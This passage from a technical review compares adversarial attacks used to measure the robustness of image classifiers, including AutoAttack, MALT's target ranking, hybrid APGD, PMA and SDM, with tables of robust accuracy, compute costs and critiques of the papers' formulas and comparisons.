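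Using fewer images makes the measured accuracy noisier but doesn't bias it. With a robust accuracy near 68%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points for 1,000 images and about 1.8 for 2,500. Using fewer steps can only raise the measured accuracy, however many images there are. Wang's 0.5-point difference could come from using fewer images or fewer steps, because accuracy on 2,500 images can easily differ by that much from accuracy on the full test set.

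Wang argues that the comparisons still hold because every network is tested the same way. The argument works for the image sample, since all the networks are tested on the same images. It is less certain for the number of steps, because a short attack favors networks that take more steps to break. His largest gain, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, is much larger than any likely effect of the short attack. His smallest gains, 0.4 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-100, are about as large as the discrepancy with the leaderboard.

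Scionis and colleagues instead give every image the same number of passes, either 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. Their attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they can't stop at the first error. By the estimate above, AutoAttack's passes per image increase with robust accuracy and reach 4,000, the smallest of these numbers, at about 40%. On the CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, 4,000 passes are about 20 times what AutoAttack needs. On the one with 67.8%, they are 60% of what AutoAttack needs and gave the same accuracy.

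The passes were divided among the attacks by repeatedly making the addition that gave the largest improvement per pass, averaged over 17 networks and a range of perturbation sizes. With a per-pixel limit and 12,000 passes, 8,700 went to untargeted restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. With a Euclidean limit, 4,700 went to targeted runs. The allocation wasn't tuned for the single perturbation size that benchmarks use, which may explain why the per-pixel result seems to contradict the value of targets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At that size, with a per-pixel limit, AutoAttack was still 0.2 points stronger on average on the 13 networks that weren't used to choose the allocation.

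They also describe a safe way to stop testing a whole network early. Suppose an established defence has been attacked with the full 12,000 passes per image and a new one with only 4,000. If the new defence already has lower robust accuracy at every perturbation size, more passes can only lower its figures further, so the evaluator can reject it and save 8,000 passes per image. If it looks better after 4,000 passes, the evaluator has to continue, because later runs may still cause errors on images it has classified correctly so far.

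## Choosing nine targets out of a thousand classes: the MALT attack

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class, so their order affects only the amount of computation. On ImageNet, they cover only 9 of the 999 wrong classes, so the choice of targets limits which images an attack can break. If the only reachable class isn't among the nine, the image counts as robust however good the search is.

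Trying every wrong class would take nearly 200,000 passes for each image that the network still classifies correctly. Swin-L, a robust ImageNet network, still classifies 2,992 of 5,000 test images correctly after the strongest attack described below. Trying every wrong class on those images would take about 600 million passes, compared with 5.4 million for nine targets each.

AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), which Melamed and colleagues proposed in 2024, also tries nine classes but chooses them by their estimated distance from the image. In two of their ImageNet examples, AutoAttack fails and MALT succeeds by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

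### Dividing the gap by the slope

A class with a high logit can still be hard to reach if its logit barely rises, relative to the true one, as the image changes. MALT therefore divides the logit gap by the rate at which the best change closes it:

$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla z_y - \nabla z_t \rVert}.$$

For a linear classifier, the gradients are the weights, and $d_t$ is the exact Euclidean distance to the border with class $t$. The most effective input change of a given length points along $w_t - w_y$ and reduces the gap between the two logits by its length times $\lVert w_t - w_y\rVert$. The class with the smallest $d_t$ is therefore the easiest target.

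DeepFool and FAB already choose classes with a ratio like this, but they recompute it at every step, whereas MALT computes it once, on the unaltered image.

Here is a made-up linear classifier with two inputs that correctly labels an image "cat". The last column is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference, which gives the distance under a per-pixel limit.

| Wrong class | Logit gap | Gradient difference | Euclidean distance | Per-pixel distance |
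|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | (3, 0) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Truck | 1.0 | (8, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Ship | 1.2 | (6, 6) | 0.141 | 0.100 |

Dog has the highest logit among the wrong classes but is the farthest class by either measure. With a Euclidean budget of 0.13, an attack targeting dog can narrow the logit gap of 0.6 by at most 0.39, so it fails. An attack targeting truck can make up a difference of 1.04, just enough to close its gap of 1.0. The budget is too small to reach ship.

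### The sign and the norm in the published formula

The published lemma has a sign error. Melamed and colleagues write the numerator as the target's score minus the predicted class's score, which is negative for every wrong class, and choose the class with the smallest value. In the example, the values are −0.125 for truck, −0.141 for ship and −0.200 for dog, so the formula as written picks dog, the worst target. Their perturbation formula also points the wrong way. For truck it gives (−0.125, 0), which widens the gap from 1.0 to 2.0.

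The proof omits the absolute value on the grounds that the target's score must end up higher. That is true for the altered image, but the numerator is computed on the original. The lemma also omits the classifier's constants $b_t$, so it requires them to be equal.

Reversing the sign and using the full logits fixes all of these problems. The algorithm uses the full logits but keeps the negative sign, and it doesn't specify the order in which to sort the scores before taking the "top" classes. The right order puts the scores closest to zero first. Melamed and colleagues call the ratio a distance in their presentation slides, which makes the intention clear. Their experiments must have used the right order, because most of the successes come from the classes that MALT ranks first.

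The lemma concerns the Euclidean size of the change, but all the experiments use a per-pixel limit. In the example, ship is the only class reachable with a per-pixel budget of 0.11, yet the Euclidean ranking puts truck first.

On real images the two rankings may differ little. For $n$ pixel values, the sum of absolute values of a gradient difference is between 1 and $\sqrt{n}$ times its Euclidean norm, depending on how evenly the difference is spread over the pixels. If this spread is similar for all classes, both norms give nearly the same order. A different order matters only if it pushes a reachable class out of the first nine. Melamed and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two norms, though it would take no extra passes through the network.

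### The attack and its settings

MALT treats each image as follows:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. Compute each one's gradient on the unaltered image, using one backward pass per class, and rank the classes by $d_t$.
3. Run targeted APGD with the DLR loss for 100 steps towards each of the nine nearest classes in turn.
4. Stop at the first run that finds an error.

The ranking takes 100 passes and the nine runs take 1,800, so attacking an image takes 1,900 passes if all nine runs fail, less than 1% of the number needed to try every class. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes, so MALT ranks all of them. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant does not change the ranking, because the gap and the gradients scale by the same factor.

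### Are networks linear enough for this?

A ranking computed on the original image is useful only if the gradients don't change much between that image and an adversarial example. A ReLU network is exactly linear over very short distances and highly non-linear over long ones. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are almost linear at the "mesoscopic" scale in between, which is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They mean that the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its own length over that distance.

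The proof covers two-layer networks trained on images that all lie in a flat subspace of image space. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training images, so the weights never change in directions perpendicular to the subspace. In those directions the network still has its random initial weights, and the changes in the slopes of its many units largely cancel out. Earlier theoretical work had found adversarial examples in those directions.

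This argument doesn't carry over easily to the networks that MALT attacks. It requires a smooth activation function whose slope never falls below a fixed positive value, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the training images stay in the subspace, but adversarial training adds altered images that can leave it.

The bound is also loose at realistic budgets. With a per-pixel limit of 4/255, an ImageNet image can move a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. If the first layer has 150,000 units and the activation's smoothness constant is 1, the theorem allows the gradient to change by up to about 1.3. The companion theorem only guarantees a gradient length of at least about the activation's smallest slope, which is below 1 for the suggested smoothed leaky ReLU. The allowed change can therefore exceed the guaranteed length, so the theorem explains why high dimension helps but doesn't guarantee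 the ranking at this budget.

Two other theoretical results support the same conclusion. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that in convolutional networks with random weights, with high probability, the output has absolute value at most $a$, the gradient has norm at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a radius of $2a/C$. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least $(2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3$, which is enough to make a positive output negative. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves approximate linearity for trained networks, but only for data from a particular artificial distribution.

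Melamed and colleagues also measured the linearity of two robust networks, one for CIFAR-100 and Swin-L for ImageNet. They moved each test image to the edge of the budget in 100 equal steps and compared the gradient along the way with the gradient at the original image. The gradient hardly changed when the image moved in random directions. When the image moved in the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient little, but the changes added up and varied a lot between images.

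The average total change was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many pixel values. The MALT paper takes this as support for almost-linearity, which predicts that the change shouldn't grow with dimension. But the ImageNet budget was half as large per pixel, which by itself tends to make a network look more linear. The two networks also had different designs, so comparing them can't establish how linearity depends on dimension.

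In a second test they compared the logits on the way to an adversarial example with the straight lines that the original gradient predicts. The two looked similar in the examples they show. The logits were less linear for the image that MALT attacked successfully by targeting the 52nd class, and they suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the approximation is worst on the images where a good ranking matters most. But MALT doesn't need accurate distances, because it only has to place a reachable class among the first nine of 100.

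### Results on nine networks

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 networks with a budget of 8/255 and five ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255. They timed the attacks on samples of 400 CIFAR-100 images and 200 ImageNet images, each described as 4% of the test set, which implies test sets of 10,000 and 5,000 images. The table converts the differences in accuracy into numbers of images. "WRN" stands for wide residual network, and the first number after it is the number of layers.

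| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (diffusion data) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 (diffusion data) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (Cui) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 (Gowal) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.42 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.18 |
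| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.22 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.86 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.02 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.00 |

MALT was never weaker than AutoAttack, but it broke only ten more images in total across the five ImageNet networks. Melamed and colleagues also report that it broke every image AutoAttack broke.

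The CIFAR-100 comparison is biased towards MALT. MALT's results vary from run to run, and the paper reports the best of five runs on each network, while it copies AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. Those figures also don't show which images broke, so the claim that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke is better supported on ImageNet, where both attacks were run.

Later measurements show how much such totals can vary. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) ran ordinary targeted APGD, with no new ranking, on the two CIFAR-100 networks trained with diffusion images. It left 38.81% and 42.70% of the images unbroken, only two and four images more than MALT's best of five runs. On the smaller network, running an untargeted attack before the targeted one left as much as 38.84%. Adding an attack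 can't increase the number of unbroken images, so random variation must account for at least three images.

The seven images that MALT broke and AutoAttack missed on Gowal's network are harder to attribute to chance. Melamed and colleagues show them in an appendix. MALT broke each one through a class outside the nine with the highest logits, and AutoAttack never targets those classes. Another run of AutoAttack might still break some of the seven through one of the nine classes it does target.

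### What the ranking adds by itself

MALT ranks the classes differently from AutoAttack and omits three of its four attacks. The final conference version of the paper separates the effects of these two changes on Swin-L. Targeted APGD on the nine highest logits left 59.94% of the images unbroken, the full AutoAttack left 59.90%, and MALT left 59.84%. Changing only the ranking therefore broke five more images, while adding AutoAttack's other three attacks to targeted APGD broke two more.

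The ranking also takes little compute. The model classifies about 79% of the 5,000 images correctly before the attack, so ranking their classes takes about 400,000 passes, or 80,000 for each of the five extra images. By the estimate in the previous section, AutoAttack takes about 30 million passes on this test set, of which targeted APGD takes 5 to 6 million. The other three attacks therefore take about 12 million passes for each of their two images.

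The loss matters more than the choice of classes. On the same network, Melamed and colleagues combined MALT's ranking with APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which left 60.52% of images correctly classified, and with targeted FAB, which left 60.64%. These attacks succeeded on 29 and 35 fewer images, respectively, than the DLR loss with the simple logit ranking.

They also ranked all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet instead of the first 100. This raised the number of passes per surviving image from 1,900 to 2,800, but accuracy on Swin-L stayed at 59.84%. Classes with very low logits therefore seem not worth ranking, at least on this network.

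### Where the speed-up comes from

AutoAttack takes up to 9,727 passes, 5.1 times MALT's 1,900. Its two APGD attacks account for only 2,000 of those passes, so running them without FAB and Square would already be 4.9 times faster than running all of AutoAttack. Nearly all of MALT's speed-up therefore comes from leaving out FAB and Square.

A better ranking lets the attack break images earlier, but this saves few passes. On Swin-L, about 60% of the images take all 1,900 passes, and only 19% break. Even if MALT always succeeded on its first target, it would take about 1,200 passes per image, of which fewer than 60 would be used on images that break.

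The speed-up was smaller on CIFAR-100, averaging about 3.5 compared with 5 on ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues attribute this to the higher success rates, because fewer images go through all four AutoAttack attacks. That explains only part of the difference. For the first CIFAR-100 network, the same kind of estimate gives about 3,900 passes per image for AutoAttack and at least 840 for MALT, so the speed-up should be at most about 4.7, but the measured value was 3.36. The two attacks' passes may also differ in running time, since most of AutoAttack's are forward passes.

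*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports almost the same speed-up without ranking the classes. BETA, the attack that Robey and colleagues built on their margin theorem, runs a targeted search for every class and keeps the best result. On the leading RobustBench networks, it was on average 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack did not estimate their robustness any better.

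### What dropping FAB and Square risks

FAB seems safer to omit than Square. Wang leaves FAB out because it was much less effective than the other attacks on his networks, but he keeps Square. Because Square uses no gradients, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats its presence in AutoAttack as protection against overestimating the robustness of networks that obscure their gradients.

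MALT uses gradients both to choose its targets and to attack them. If a network's outputs are flat near the original image and jump further away, the gradient norms at that image are nearly meaningless, and so is the target ranking based on them. On the network with jumping outputs, Square broke many images that all the gradient attacks had missed. MALT's comparison doesn't test this weakness, because all nine of its networks come from the RobustBench leaderboard and MALT's results on them agree closely with AutoAttack's. For a new kind of defence, it would be sensible to also run Square on a sample of the images that survive MALT.

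Adding more attacks to AutoAttack can improve its success rate as little as MALT does, while taking much more computation. For a network trained to have small gradients, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that AutoAttack+ raised attack success by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation as standard AutoAttack.

### Better losses as an alternative to better rankings

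*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports gains of the same size without changing how the targets are chosen. Its PMA attack is untargeted and maximises the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability, instead of the same difference in logits. PMA+ adds the usual nine targeted APGD runs. On 11 ImageNet networks, PMA+ reduced robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.09 points further than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the time.

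The CIFAR-100 tests of PMA+ appear to include all four of MALT's networks, judging by the accuracy before the attack. PMA+ broke two, three and one more images than MALT on the first three networks in the table above, and four fewer on Gowal's. A separate run of AutoAttack in these tests left 38.79% accuracy on the first network, the same as MALT, so MALT's four-image gain over AutoAttack there disappears when this run is used.

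The ImageNet figures can't be compared this way. Both papers tested a Swin-B network with 76.22% accuracy before the attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 56.56% in one paper and 54.30% in the other. The images or the software must have differed, and the 2.26-point gap is about 100 times MALT's gain on the network. PMA+ leaves the choice of the nine classes open, so an evaluator could add MALT's ranking to it, which would take another 100 passes per image.

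None of these comparisons shows how many breakable images all the attacks miss, because none of them covered all 999 wrong classes. Trying every wrong class on a random 100 of Swin-L's survivors would take about 20 million passes, fewer than one AutoAttack evaluation of the whole test set. If none of the 100 broke, the 3% limit from the previous section would apply, and the error in robust accuracy would be at most about 1.8 points. A sample that small could reveal a serious flaw in the choice of targets, but not one as small as MALT's gains.

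## Untargeted attacks of 2026 that aim to replace the per-class runs

MALT picks its nine targets more carefully than AutoAttack, but it still makes nine runs on every image that none of them fools. Two 2026 papers try to find nearly all the same errors by changing the loss during a single untargeted run.

This could work because an untargeted run can, in principle, reach anything that a targeted run finds. Targets help when an untargeted run moves too early toward a wrong class that it can't reach. Changing the loss can avoid this, as two of the linear examples above show. In the harsher one-input example, only cross-entropy reliably reaches the error, and in the two-input example of Robey and colleagues, only the margin loss does. A run that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the margin loss succeeds in both.

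### Switching losses halfway through a run

Antoniou and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 using plain PGD with a fixed step size and 100 steps. Their attack maximises cross-entropy for the first 50 steps, then continues from there with the margin or DLR loss for the other 50. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 networks and 2.08 points on ImageNet networks, compared with the better of the two losses alone.

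They also varied how the losses were combined, on 15 CIFAR-10 networks:

- **Order.** Cross-entropy followed by DLR was stronger than the reverse on every network, by about half a point on average.
- **Separate runs.** Two independent runs of 50 steps, one per loss, were weaker than the combined run on every network, by 0.28 points on average. The second loss therefore benefits from the point that the first one reached.
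- **Similar losses.** Switching from the margin loss to DLR, which is the margin loss with a denominator, gave almost exactly the same result as the margin loss alone.

(Their two-input illustration doesn't work with the printed numbers. By the formula for linear classifiers, the two wrong classes stay at least 0.24 and 0.12 behind the true class within the Euclidean budget of 0.4, so no attack could succeed.)

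The paper doesn't compare the method with targeted runs, but its results on the TRADES network allow a rough comparison. A single run of 100 steps with three losses left 53.41% of the images correctly classified. Croce and Hein had measured 54.04% after five restarts of untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 53.10% after targeted runs at nine classes. The single run therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the untargeted and targeted results.

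### Hybrid APGD

Al-Najjar and Jelasity apply the same idea to APGD, which computes a gradient at the starting point before its main loop. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for this gradient and DLR for all later ones, so cross-entropy directs only the first move. With a per-pixel limit, this first step of 2ε sends every pixel to one end of its range, so cross-entropy determines the corner of the budget from which DLR begins. Variant B, the control, uses DLR for the first move and cross-entropy for the rest.

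Variant A+ adds a few steps between the two phases of Variant A. In each one, the attack finds the class with the tenth-highest logit for each image and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from that class, but the loss also affects other logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, the next three classes have 3, 1 and 0, and the tenth has −2. The gradient of the negated loss is then −0.12 for the true class, 0 for the second, +0.17 each for the third and fourth, and −0.22 for the tenth. The added steps therefore lower the true class's logit and raise those of two wrong classes other than the leading one, which may be why they help.

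The attack makes these steps until the tenth-ranked classes stabilize. After each step it measures the share of images in the batch whose tenth-ranked class did not change. When this share rises by more than its average change so far, the attack switches to ordinary DLR. It then uses the same number of extra steps for all later batches. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried only the tenth rank and note that the choice deserves more study. The tenth-ranked class is the least likely one on CIFAR-10 but ranks above 90 others on CIFAR-100.

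They tested the variants with one run of 100 steps on wide residual networks trained with images from a diffusion model. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives robust accuracy. Each pixel may change by up to 8/255, except in the rows marked "Euclidean", where the whole change may have a length of up to 128/255.

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Variant B | Variant A | Variant A+ | Nine targets |
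|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 69.55% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 72.88% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 43.01% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 47.19% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 42.70% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 67.51% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
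| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 36.45% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, Euclidean | 84.45% | 83.86% | 84.06% | 83.68% | 83.65% | 83.63% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, Euclidean | 85.63% | 85.20% | 85.30% | 84.96% | 84.89% | 84.85% |

On the first network, APGD-CE took 272 seconds on one H100 graphics card, Variant A+ took 275, and the nine targeted runs took 1,938. Variant A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted runs in about a seventh of the time.

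Variant B was stronger than cross-entropy alone but weaker than DLR alone on every network. This agrees with Antoniou and colleagues' finding about the order of the losses, although their reversed attack did better because it gave each loss half of the steps, whereas cross-entropy guides nearly the whole run in Variant B.

SVHN has the largest remaining gap, 0.70 points, or about 180 of its 26,032 test images. Targets also helped most on SVHN, by 2.19 points over untargeted DLR. Variant A+ closed about two thirds of that 2.19-point gap, compared with 83% to 99% on the other five networks with a per-pixel limit. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't explain why SVHN is harder.

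They also attacked four networks from the RobustBench collection, with five restarts for the untargeted attacks. Variant A+ was again slightly weaker than the targeted runs on all four, by 0.03 to 0.16 points. It took 53% to 59% as long as the targeted runs, because the restarts used up most of the time saved.

### The same accuracy from older attacks

Al-Najjar and Jelasity compare their variants only with other versions of APGD. Xie and colleagues had already run several mixed-loss attacks on four of the same networks, giving each attack one run of 100 steps. The two papers' figures for ordinary APGD with cross-entropy and DLR differ by less than 0.1 points, so their results can be compared to about that accuracy.

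The table adds two attacks described earlier. The margin decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues first optimizes one term of the margin loss, then the full loss. PMA does the same with probabilities instead of logits.

| Network | Margin decomposition (2020) | Alternating losses (2022) | PMA (2024) | Variant A+ (2026) | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 67.42% | 67.46% | 67.33% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
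| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 70.74% | 70.87% | 70.67% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 38.93% | 39.07% | 38.92% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.86% | 43.00% | 42.83% | 42.88% | 42.70% |

Variant A+'s results never differ from those of the 2020 attack by more than two images, and PMA is slightly stronger than both on all four networks. A single untargeted run could therefore nearly match nine targeted runs years before 2026. Hybrid APGD shows that a very small change to the standard code is enough to do this.

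It isn't clear why the older attacks work. Ma and colleagues designed theirs to deal with imbalanced gradients, where one term of the margin loss dominates the other. Antoniou and colleagues point out that their losses contain several logits and should suffer from the same imbalance, yet their attack was stronger on 13 of 15 networks. They suggest that the benefit comes from the change of loss itself. The distance between successive steps jumped when their attack switched losses, which is consistent with this explanation.

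*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses at once instead of switching between them. Four of the losses came from automated searches for better loss functions. The attack looks for a small set of altered images in which each loss is high on at least one image. With a set of one, a single altered image has to raise all eight losses together. On the first network in the table, this left 67.75% of the images unbroken after 50 steps. Eight separate runs, one per loss, left 67.56%, and 40 runs (five restarts for each loss) left 67.33%. The 40 runs were no stronger than the nine targeted runs, although they took 2,000 steps per image rather than 900. PMA also left 67.33%, in 100 steps.

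Dividing the steps between restarts can weaken the attack. When Xie and colleagues split PMA's 100 steps between five restarts, this network's accuracy under attack rose from 67.33% to 67.65%.

### Run times and early stopping

The cost formula for early stopping can also be tested against the H100 times. Let $s$ be the share of correctly classified images that survive all nine targets. If every breakable image breaks on the first target, the nine runs take $1 + 8s$ times as long as one untargeted run. Without early stopping, they would take nine times as long.

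| WRN-28-10 network | $s$ | APGD-CE | Nine targets | Measured ratio | $1 + 8s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 0.88 | 283 s | 2,339 s | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 0.73 | 272 s | 1,938 s | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.67 | 732 s | 4,965 s | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 213 s | 1,241 s | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.48 | 648 s | 3,294 s | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The measured ratios fall with $s$ as the formula predicts and are always slightly above the minimum. If the whole excess came from runs on images that break, those images would take 1.5 to 3 runs to break on average. But some of it may arise because batches shrink as images drop out, and graphics cards process small batches less efficiently.

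The APGD-CE times also fit the formula. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks have the same architecture and were tested on the same number of images. The CIFAR-100 network classifies 79% as many images correctly before the attack, and its APGD-CE run took 78% as long.

AutoAttack runs APGD-CE before the targeted attack. On the CIFAR-10 network with the per-pixel limit, this order took 2,106 seconds and left 67.31% of the images unbroken, while the targeted runs alone took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. On all eight networks in the first table, running APGD-CE first took 3% to 12% longer and changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points.

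By the previous estimate, this order adds $1 - fN$ runs per attacked image, where $f$ is the share of images that the first run breaks and $N$ is the number of targeted runs that each of those images would otherwise have taken. Here $f$ is 0.24 and the extra 167 seconds take as long as 0.61 runs, so $N$ is about 1.6. The first run would save time only if $N$ exceeded 4.

Starting with Variant A+ instead of APGD-CE makes the combination slightly faster and stronger, at 2,080 seconds and 67.25%. The gain over APGD-CE is at most eight images in 10,000 on any of the eight networks, so the main reason to use Variant A+ is that an evaluator can stop after it. Continuing with the nine targets on this network breaks 19 more images and takes another 1,805 seconds, or 95 seconds per extra image. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, continuing breaks nine more images and takes about 17 minutes for each.

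### SDM and images with a high loss that are still classified correctly

The second attack starts from a weakness of cross-entropy. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original:

| | True class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | fails |
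| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | succeeds |

The first version has the higher loss, but the classifier still labels it correctly, so an attack that keeps the input with the highest cross-entropy would keep the failed one. Robey and colleagues had shown the same problem with a linear classifier, and the SDM example shows it on a trained network.

To see how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues collected the images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. They found 190 on a ResNet-18. PGD's failed versions of these images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the Carlini–Wagner attack's successful versions. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190. Liu and colleagues report that SDM removes 90% to 95% of these cases, but they chose the images because PGD had failed on them, so the comparison favours any other attack. Their ResNet-34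 results are less open to this objection, since SDM broke 2.24% more of the test images than PGD, and the totals imply that it missed almost none of the images that PGD broke.

SDM stands for Sequential Difference Maximization. It divides its steps into cycles of five stages, and each stage continues from where the last one ended. A run of 100 steps has two cycles with ten steps per stage. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class, $p_y$. In stage $n$, while the image is still correctly classified, the loss is

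$$L_n = \frac{p_{max} - p_y}{p_{max} - p_{(n)}},$$

where $p_{max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest probability overall. A tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero.

If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and the next two classes have 0.30 and 0.15, the stage 3 loss is (0.30 − 0.40)/(0.30 − 0.15) = −0.67. If the third class then falls to 0.10 and the other two stay the same, the loss rises to −0.50. Stages 3 to 5 therefore push down the third, fourth and fifth classes in turn, so that their probability can go to the leading wrong class. Once the image is misclassified, the loss uses a different denominator to keep pushing in the same direction.

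While the classifier is right, the second-highest probability is also the highest wrong-class probability, so their difference in the denominator of the stage 2 loss is zero and only the tiny constant remains. The loss is then $p_{max} - p_y$ multiplied by a very large constant, which doesn't change the signs of the gradient. SDM's first two stages are therefore one of the sequences used in PMA, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024. SDM adds the later stages and the repeated cycles. Liu and colleagues don't compare SDM with PMA, so their results don't show whether these additions help.

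### SDM against AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues report that SDM's success rate is on average 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. They compared the attacks on eight ResNet-34 networks that they trained themselves. VAT is ordinary adversarial training, and MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of it. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from the success rates they report.

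| Network | SDM, 500 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VAT | 41.21% | 41.30% | 40.98% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 45.57% | 44.90% | 44.65% |
| CIFAR-10, HAT | 47.08% | 46.76% | 46.22% |
| CIFAR-10, LOAT | 48.96% | 48.61% | 48.20% |
| CIFAR-100, VAT | 19.37% | 19.59% | 19.22% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 22.11% | 21.78% | 21.31% |
| CIFAR-100, HAT | 23.24% | 22.95% | 22.48% |
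| CIFAR-100, LOAT | 25.83% | 25.52% | 25.07% |

SDM was stronger than AutoAttack on the two VAT networks and weaker on the other six, by 0.29 to 0.67 points. The last column is the best evidence for SDM, since replacing APGD with SDM made AutoAttack stronger on all eight networks. But this combination still includes FAB, which is normally targeted as well. After SDM, FAB and Square together broke another 0.66% of the images on average.

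An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reported different results. With 1,000 steps on WRN-28-10 networks and a per-pixel limit, SDM was stronger than AutoAttack by 0.19 to 0.71 points on the CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, MART, HAT and LOAT. The different networks and numbers of steps may explain the change. Either way, whether SDM beats AutoAttack depends on the network and settings.

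Neither version compares SDM with targeted APGD alone. The main tests of 2026 run APGD untargeted, with ten restarts of 50 steps. They almost certainly use the cross-entropy loss, since APGD's results stay within about a point of PGD's even on the CIFAR-10 MART network, where the Carlini–Wagner attack broke over 4 points more. The 2025 version also included untargeted APGD with the DLR loss. There, SDM led the DLR version by an average of 1.57 points and the cross-entropy version by 2.80. SDM's lead of more than 4 points in 2026 therefore mostly reflects a weak baseline.

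The comparison at small numbers of steps also favours SDM, because Liu and colleagues split APGD's steps between five restarts when the total is 100 or fewer. With ten steps in total, each restart gets two, which is too few for APGD to explore.

The cost formula suggests that SDM with 500 steps takes no less computation than trying nine classes. Five hundred steps take about 1,000 passes per image. Nine targeted runs with early stopping should take about 830 to 950 passes if the CIFAR-10 networks in the table classify 85% of the images correctly before the attack, and about 430 to 530 if the CIFAR-100 networks classify 60% correctly. These are minimum estimates, because the attack has to try several targets on some images before it succeeds. However, the saving that Liu and colleagues report is relative to AutoAttack as a whole, including FAB and Square.

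With 100 steps, SDM is clearly faster than AutoAttack. On Swin-L, with a per-pixel budget of 8/255, it took 3.12 hours on one graphics card and left 29.69% of the ImageNet images unbroken, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours and left 29.48%. Liu and colleagues compared 100-step SDM with AutoAttack only on this network, and again the result doesn't show how much of AutoAttack's time went to the targeted APGD runs.

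### Images that only the targets break

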